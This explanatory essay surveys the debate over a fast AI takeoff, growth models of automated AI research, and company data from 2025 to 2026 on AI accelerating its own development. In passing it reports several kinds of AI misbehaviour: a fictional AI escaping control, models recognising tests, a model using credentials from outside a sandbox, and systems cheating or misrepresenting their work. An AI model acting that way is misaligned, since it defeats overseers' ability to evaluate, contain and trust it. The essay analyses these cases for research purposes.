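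Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that even a new method would probably share a lot with today's systems. It would almost certainly use neural networks, as the brain does, and probably deep learning. This makes it less likely that researchers would have to start from nothing. The overlap is only mildly reassuring about values, because DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero also used deep learning and learned nothing from human text.

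When people ask why nobody has already found such a valuable algorithm, Byrnes compares it to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof might look elegant afterwards and still take a very long time to find. His general point stands, but he doubted that AI systems would find the new algorithm, and the wave of AI results in mathematics in 2026 makes it more likely that they would. Several companies with similar systems might then find it at nearly the same time, which would make the takeoff less local than he expects.

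### The book and its reviewers

Yudkowsky and Soares presented their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They divide history into the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after, and argue that engineers must build something in the first period that works in the second. They compare the task with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach once it has left.

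The story in the middle of the book involves a large jump in ability that doesn't come from self-improvement. A company runs an AI called Sable overnight on 200,000 chips, with a new technique that lets it think on all of them together. Sable escapes and gains power, but for a long time it avoids building a smarter successor because it doesn't know how to align one with its own goals.

Several reviewers thought the book's case depended on a fast takeoff that it hardly defended. Clara Collier made this objection in the magazine *Asterisk*, arguing that people get only one try if AI leaps from harmless to deadly, but could learn from many weaker systems if it improves gradually. The philosopher Will MacAskill also thought the book relied on a sudden leap without arguing for it. Alexander, who found much of the book persuasive, was uneasy that its story starts with a sudden technical breakthrough.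 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier that a fast takeoff would make matters worse but that the argument doesn't need one, since gradual progress also leads to a first AI that could defeat humanity.

Harms is right that there would be a first time, but first tries often succeed after a good rehearsal. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, two months after Apollo 10 had flown nearly the whole mission and come within about 15 km of the surface. To conclude that everyone dies because we have one try, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that no rehearsal would be close enough. A large jump in ability is one reason to think so, and an AI that behaves well until it can win is another. Without the jump, their confidence rests mostly on the AI's ability to deceive.

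### What tests of today's models can show

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, calls most of today's language models "pretty well aligned" despite some issues. Any forecast of whether alignment would survive a sudden jump in ability depends on why these models have done so little harm.

In October 2026, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had said that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

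The effect of a jump in ability depends on why the risk was low beforehand. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has seriously bad aims, and a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe. The risk is then 0.1%. If a jump raises the 1% to 50% and leaves the model's aims unchanged, the risk rises to 5%. But if the original 0.1% came from a 0.1% chance of bad aims in a model already fully able to cause a catastrophe, extra ability alone would add nothing. METR's explanation is closer to the first case, where the risk rises fiftyfold without a sharp left turn because the jump removes the weakness that had been keeping people safe.

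Better behaviour in tests is less reassuring when models can tell that they are being tested. *Help Net Security* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. But the new model also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic said made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of the model had considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

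A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the finding doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 was pretending. But it does make good test results weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Even after 1,000 tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. If the model considered that it might be in a test in 96% of them, only 40 remain in which it didn't, and no failures in 40 tests is compatible with a failure rate of about 7%. Even those 40 count only if the model's visible reasoning includes everything that affects what it does.

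A more able model would probably be better at recognising tests, and it might have more to gain from passing them. Developers can make tests more realistic, but they can't safely give a model a real opportunity to take over to see what it does.

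## Mathematical models of AI that speeds up AI research (2023–2026)

Whether AI ability could jump suddenly depends on how much AI can speed up AI research. In 2008 Hanson complained that nobody had tested Yudkowsky's ideas about recursion the way economists test theories of growth. Since then, economists and forecasters have built growth models of AI research and tried to fit them to data.

Tom Davidson published an early model, the compute-centric model, in 2023. It covered research on chips, rising spending on computing power, and AI that can do only part of the work, according to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). Most later models are about whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion while the stock of chips stays the same, a narrower question that Thorstad's evidence about chips couldn't settle. Software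 here means everything except hardware, including algorithms, training methods and data.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a small example to show when progress would speed up. Suppose one AI does all the research and writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, then four AIs need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 3 papers and 1.5 months, the third takes 4.5 papers and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into the first eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. As with chip density,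 progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last.

### The growth equation

The general version comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Then, leaving out a constant,

d*A*/d*t* = *E*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, doubling their number less than doubles the speed, because they get in one another's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, the same team produces the same percentage improvement every year. If it is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

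Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so labour grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *E* with a constant times *A* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *cA*^(λ−β)

Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio *r* = λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. As software improves, its growth rate rises if *r* is above 1, falls if *r* is below 1, and stays the same if *r* is exactly 1.

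Ord instead uses *r* for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which is the *p* in the earlier table of doubling times for Yudkowsky's equation. Both versions of *r* pass 1 where λ equals β, but otherwise they can differ a lot. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the ratio λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01 in this equation, so *r* is about 1.39 and λ−β is 0.39. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

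Each time software doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long. Growth becomes ten times faster after about eight and a half doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They took the first doubling to last 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software already improves the efficiency of training. The nine doublings then last

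4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, progress would be ten times faster than today, so a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. The equation reaches infinity only two months later, after about 19 months in all. Nobody involved expects infinite progress, but the short gap shows how steep the curve is by then.

The speed of the takeoff depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio, *r*. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe of people or machines working in parallel. The table lowers both exponents but keeps *r* at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

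| λ | β | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time until growth is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 months |

All three rows describe an intelligence explosion with the same returns to research effort, but the last leaves people more than twice as long to respond.

The starting speed is also a guess. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that one researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000. If AIs of expert ability needed no more computing power than today's systems, those computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. With such a workforce, the first doubling should take less than 4.5 months, and the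 times in the last column would shrink in proportion.

But the equation gives absurd results when applied directly to a sudden arrival of that many researchers. With λ at 1.40, a workforce a thousand times larger would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, and the first doubling would take 12 minutes. Experiments take time to run, and some discoveries have to wait for others. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill make the same objection in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), and point to a modified equation by the economist Philip Trammell. In that version, the current quality of the software limits what researchers can achieve at any moment, so suddenly adding a huge number of them can't immediately produce a huge increase in progress.

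### How well do we know *r*?

The values of λ and β in the 17-month example are averages of estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with how fast software improved. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71.

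Eth and Davidson had already collected similar figures from other kinds of software. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of planning under constraints), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These estimates are less relevant to modern AI, but they show how much returns vary between kinds of software.

Counting papers misses a lot of research. For example, many language models use residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network and came largely from computer vision. The effect on the estimate of *r* depends on how fast the missing effort grew. Suppose software doubled four times while the counted papers doubled three times, which makes *r* about 1.3. The true *r* would be 2 if total effort, including the missing part, doubled only twice, and 0.8 if it doubled five times. Ho and Whitfill think academic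 research probably grew more slowly than research inside AI companies, so estimates that leave out academic research would be too low.

A more basic problem with the historical record is that software improved while computing power was growing very quickly, so some of the progress may have depended on the extra chips. The transformer architecture, for instance, improves large training runs much more than small ones. If researchers could find such improvements only because they kept getting more computing power, *r* would be lower once the stock of chips stopped growing.

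Other omissions may make the estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as better tools for a model to use. They also treat a smarter AI as worth some number of ordinary ones, although many mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher has. Eth and Davidson thought that counting the improvements made outside training algorithms might double *r*, and that counting new abilities might double it again. Their best guess was between about 1 and 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. These adjustments are informed guesses. The evidence makes acceleration plausible, but *r* could easily be above or below 1.

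### Would researchers run out of computing power?

AIs that do research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. If the number of these AIs doubles every few months while the number of chips stays the same, each one has less computing power for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's spending that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research effort and labour for the other third. In one standard economic formula, doubling labour while keeping computing power fixed multiplies total effort by the cube root of 2, or 1.26. This divides *r* by three, so the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. On that formula, AI research would speed up at first and then slow down.

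The formula assumes that labour can replace missing computing power to some extent, but not easily. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily, comparing wages, computing prices, staff numbers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The measure is called the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It is 2 if companies use 2% more computing power per employee when computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. When σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. When it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power eventually caps research, however many AIs are working.

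Their basic model gives a σ of 2.58, so limited computing power wouldn't prevent an explosion. In their second model, useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the training runs of the best current models. Progress then depends on how many of these large experiments a company can afford, and σ comes out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers could cause one by themselves.

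The result therefore depends on whether experiments must grow with the leading AI models, and the data are too weak to show which mathematical model is right. There are only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had computing figures for training but not for research, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. The exact fraction matters little if it stayed the same, but if it changed, the second model could be badly wrong. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and experiments the other 90%.

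The result that favors an explosion is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, σ in the basic model fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, but by their own conditions a σ below 1 means that computing power becomes a bottleneck. The margin of error is wide enough that the true value could be above or below 1.

Eth and Davidson argue that AI systems doing research could find ways around a shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. A large AI workforce could also check every experiment for bugs, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and study the results in more depth. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from far smaller models, which suggests that small experiments can be informative. More efficient software doesn't help if companies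 use the computing power it frees to train larger leading models and the experiments have to grow to match. Better use of small experiments would help, but Whitfill and Wu's second model doesn't allow for AI getting better at this.

Software progress could also accelerate greatly before a bottleneck takes effect. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case in which σ is about 0.83. Unlimited AI labour would then make software progress about 30 times as fast as today. The pace would fall again as ideas became harder to find, so this isn't an explosion in the mathematical sense, though it might look like one for the first few months.

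Chips may also limit the gains from better algorithms after they are discovered. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that algorithms for the main phase of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the most extreme version of this pattern, a company might gain nothing from excellent new algorithms until it bought enough chips to use them.

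Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Models can instead learn from their own attempts when a computer can check the results, which is often possible in AI research but not in biology.

### Tasks that AI can't do

The growth equation assumes that AI has taken over all of the research. Suppose instead that AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed. If the tasks have to be done one after another, research becomes ten times as fast, and further improvements in the AI's own part can't make it any faster. For research to become a hundred times as fast, AI would have to do 99% of the work instantly.

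*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. Gains in efficiency eventually stop helping because the tasks still left to humans limit the pace of research. Research can therefore keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over new tasks, and the growth equation assumes that AI has already taken them over.

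Cunningham and colleagues show how partial automation can lead to a "growth spurt" that looks like the start of an explosion. In a simple example, training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to nothing, training would still need half as much as before. Progress could be very fast until the improved process used little computing power, and then stall. The researchers expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

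They also separate narrow from broad abilities. An AI needs to be good at improving algorithms to keep the loop going, but not at running a hospital. So progress in optimising code might accelerate sharply while AI improved only slowly at jobs with less clear measures of success. This would fit the uneven record of 2026, with AI far stronger in mathematics than in open-ended work. A narrow acceleration could become a broad one if the AI discovered, say, a way to learn from far fewer examples.

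To find out how close the loop is to sustaining itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

1. how much software improves when research effort grows by 1%
2. how much research effort grows when AI ability grows by 1%
3. how much AI ability grows when software improves by 1%.

If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates even without more people or chips. They estimate the first number at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. They measure ability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, which makes the third number about 6.5. The second must then be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to add about 15% to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7.

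The best available figure is about 9% a point. It comes from Anthropic staff's estimate that AI had made them four times as productive, spread over 16 points of progress, and Cunningham and colleagues think the estimate is too high. Feedback at 9% is a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. By the same arithmetic as for a chain of fissions that dies out, it would still more than double the long-run growth that comes from people and chips. The gain per point has probably been rising, since early chatbots were little use to researchers and the latest models are very useful.

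These models usually leave out money. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. A software loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore accelerate with help from this slower financial loop. Companies would still have to wait for factories and power stations to be built, so this acceleration is less likely to happen within days.

### Training takes time

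According to Chan and colleagues, large training runs can take three months or more. In their 17-month example, the ninth doubling of software quality takes only about 16 days. By then, a company would have to either finish its training runs much faster or get several doublings from each one.

A company could use more efficient software both to train a better model and to finish training sooner. If software becomes four times as efficient between one model and the next, the company can use half of the gain to improve the model and the other half to finish in half the time. If this happens with each new model, a 12-week run is followed by runs of 6 weeks, 3 weeks and so on. Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by giving it further training or better tools.

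Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* tentatively concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it. In a simple model, the acceleration takes only about 20% longer. The delay is greater if the acceleration would otherwise have been very fast. An explosion in less than ten months is therefore unlikely, unless training runs become shorter before it begins or companies can make enough progress without retraining.

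A survey of self-improving systems, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), adds that a bigger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one quicker to develop. Testing may even take longer as systems become more capable.

### An infinity needs shrinking generations

Ord's theory centres on the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once around the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. The growth equation leaves this out because every small improvement in it immediately begins to produce others, which is why it can reach infinity in 19 months.

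Real improvements arrive in rounds. If each round takes at least a week, an AI can complete at most 52 in a year. Each round raises its ability by a finite amount, so its ability at the end of the year is also finite, no matter how fast the gains grow. To reach infinite ability by a certain date, the AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then.

For that to be possible, the generation times must shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. They do if each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's four-year sum. But if the rounds take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total has no limit, even though the generation time shrinks towards zero. About 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, and the number completed by any later date is still finite.

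Ord's theorem says that ability reaches infinity in a finite time if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- Ability grows past every limit if the rounds continue for ever.

The size of the individual gains hardly matters. Even gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on are enough, because they add up without limit. But if generation times shrink too slowly, no gain per round is large enough to make up for it.

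Growth can accelerate forever without becoming infinite at any finite time. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. This is faster than exponential growth, in which the percentage stays the same. After a year the measure is about 310 times its starting value, and after two years about 80 million times. It is still finite at the end of every month, because it is a product of finitely many finite numbers. Ord describes the smooth version of the curve as e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months.

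A company that saw growth of 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months would therefore know that progress was accelerating, but not how it would continue. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its whole future course, which a few measurements can't establish. For the same reason, a measured *r* above 1 is only limited evidence about later progress.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could reduce generation times to zero. Some loops are already short, such as an AI rewriting the program that gives it instructions and tools, but that program is a small part of the system and would soon be about as good as it could get. Designing a better training method takes months, and replacing today's chipmaking machines could take decades.

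He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through four phases. At first, human researchers drive ordinary exponential growth. Then AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate rises. When the generation time can't get shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Finally, the AI approaches some limit and progress levels off. This limit could be the best possible use of the available chips, or a lack of data about subjects that nobody has written down, and it could be far below the limits of intelligence.

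Growth in the third phase could be extremely fast without becoming infinite. If the shortest possible round took a week and each round improved the AI by only 10%, its ability would grow about 140-fold in a year.

### Which of these would be a FOOM?

"Intelligence explosion" means different things in these models. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for AI ability that goes to infinity in a finite time, and call the weaker case a self-sustaining acceleration. Whitfill and Wu mean explosive growth in the quality of algorithms. Eth and Davidson require only that progress keeps getting faster while the chips stay the same. Chan and colleagues mean that AI causes years of progress to happen within months or less. Their definition is the closest to FOOM because it is the only one that specifies a length of time.

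As with Yudkowsky's equation, the starting speed can matter more than crossing the threshold. With an *r* of 1.05, λ at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the equation goes to infinity, but growth takes more than ten years to become ten times faster. Eth and Davidson give an example below the threshold, with an *r* of 0.9 and a first doubling of three days. They call this a fizzle because each doubling takes longer than the last. Yet AI would go through 30 doublings in the first year, or about five years of progress at the rate of early 2025, which would be much closer to a FOOM than the first example.

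Ord makes a similar point about research that runs ten times as fast and never accelerates again. Society would have to deal with a decade of progress every year, which could be dangerous even though the progress curve has the same shape as before.

FOOM also means that AI becomes far more able than people, but most of these models don't measure ability. In the usual derivation, *A* is the efficiency of software, so doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many copies of an AI. Ord suggests calling the result a labour explosion. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely hold a conversation, would arguably have little effect on the world.

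Chan and colleagues' derivation can also apply to smarter AIs if *A* measures the efficiency of training. This requires assuming that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to the gain in ability, which they call potentially questionable. A model twice as good by that measure might do the work of two ordinary researchers or a thousand. Ord regards the labour version as something like a lower bound, since AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever it helped more. That is reasonable if greater intelligence is achievable. But if the AIs lacked some ability that research needs and couldn't work out how to acquire it, more copies would reach the same obstacle sooner without getting past it.

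Even an infinite score can be less dramatic than it sounds. Ord gives the example of the average time an AI works before it makes a mistake. If the AI stops making mistakes on a set of tasks, this time becomes infinite, though its success rate has only risen to 100%. The length of tasks that AI can complete, which METR uses to track progress, could behave in much the same way. An AI with an infinite score would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of work in the test but might still be worse than people at learning a new job.

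## What AI companies' records show about self-improvement (2025–2026)

The growth equation describes AI that does all AI research, and no company has reported reaching that point. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it didn't yet have a system that could design and develop its own successor without people. But Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research AI already does, and these have risen very quickly. A FOOM would also require each new model to speed up work on the next one by enough to keep the process going, and most of the published figures don't measure speed.

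### What the companies count

Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure covers production code that the company's records can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Some of the lines not traced to Claude came from other automatic tools rather than from people.

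The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes a measure of how much research and development AI performs itself, since an engineer who tells Claude exactly what to write may still be doing most of the thinking. Chan and colleagues report that the share AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through these two points reaches 100% in November 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which rises fastest in the middle, passes 90% in January 2027. Two points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and the tasks that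 people still lead are probably harder to hand over.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total had been below the human total. Running time is a rough measure of work, since an agent can spend an hour making no progress or do a person's daily work in ten minutes.

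OpenAI also said that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI reported that the agents' output had grown since January in every type of research work, though high-level planning was still a tiny part of the total.

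### Why a share of work is not a speed-up

Suppose AI makes half of a project's work ten times faster and people do the other half at their old speed. A 100-day project would then take 5 + 50 = 55 days, so it would go about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. Similarly, AI that instantly did 26% of a company's research and left the rest unchanged would make the research overall 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead.

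AI's share of the work can also rise without making anything faster. If a team does 100 units of work a month and AI adds 35 units of chores that nobody had time for, AI does 26% of the total, but the original 100 units take as long as before. Anthropic describes a case like this from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time, because it would hardly have spent that long on them.

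The eightfold rise in code has a similar problem. In a LessWrong discussion of the figure, started by Thomas Kwa of METR, one commenter considered engineers who had spent half their time on work other than coding. If every line needed a fixed amount of that other work, even instant coding could at most double their output. An eightfold rise therefore means that each line now gets less human attention, or that engineers had spent most of their time coding. Anthropic has found that people can't review code as fast as Claude produces it.

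In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research employees, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

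People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the experiment has become hard to repeat. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too small.

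Even an accurate figure for individual staff productivity doesn't establish how much faster AI progress becomes. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that progress would double if people worked about five times as fast. If so, a true fourfold gain would nearly double the pace of progress, which is one reason Redwood doubts the survey.

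### An outside estimate of the pace

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, until 29 October, to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. A team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

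The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Its scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

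Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, it would be about 1.2 times without AI's help.

That judgement is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the redactions covered much of its analysis of bottlenecks.

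Anthropic reported publicly in August that the speed-up from AI was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

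If METR's estimate is about right, progress can double without a fortyfold productivity gain, unless AI had helped Anthropic's staff far more than they realised. But a doubled pace alone isn't a FOOM, because it could hold steady, with Anthropic making two years of its old progress every year. METR's figure is also an average over about a year, so it can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end.

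### Can AI decide what to try next?

Anthropic thinks the main advantage people still have is judgement about what to work on and which results to trust. It tested Claude's judgement using real research sessions from early 2026. Staff picked 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn, showed Claude everything up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

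These moments favoured the AI because Anthropic had picked ones where the researcher had made a mistake. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' ideas won only about 20% of the time. If the researcher makes a mistake in one decision out of ten, a model with these scores would beat the researcher in about 24% of all decisions.

Claude does much better when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The faster code must pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

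Anthropic warned that the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so real training runs haven't become 52 times faster. The test also doesn't require Claude to decide whether the code is worth speeding up.

In April 2026, Anthropic let a group of Claude agents run a longer project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents tried to close the gap between what the strong model learns from a weak supervisor and what it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

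There is also evidence on the other side. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and can't complete some tasks without human help. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

A self-improving system has to decide which of its changes to keep, so misrepresenting results would be a serious fault. Even a system that does research quickly could make its successor worse if it reports failures as successes.

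### Where is the explosion?

Sceptics argue that if AI does so much of the companies' work, outsiders should be able to see faster progress. Ramez Naam raised this question in a September 2026 essay for the blog Noahpinion, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* Naam has also used Claude to convert Anthropic's internal score for Mythos Preview to Epoch's public scale, and found a less impressive jump than Anthropic's figures suggest. At least one older score on Naam's graph doesn't match the published number, so the conversion may contain errors.

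Anthropic wrote that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles about every four months, down from about every seven months, but its examples don't show this acceleration. It cited Claude models that could handle four-minute tasks in March 2024, tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and 12-hour tasks a year after that. The length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, though three models are too few to show a slowdown.

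Progress can also speed up without a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code, when Claude wrote very little of the company's code. Epoch noted that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Since a new training method apparently nearly doubled the pace then, another doubling in 2026 doesn't by itself show that AI caused it.

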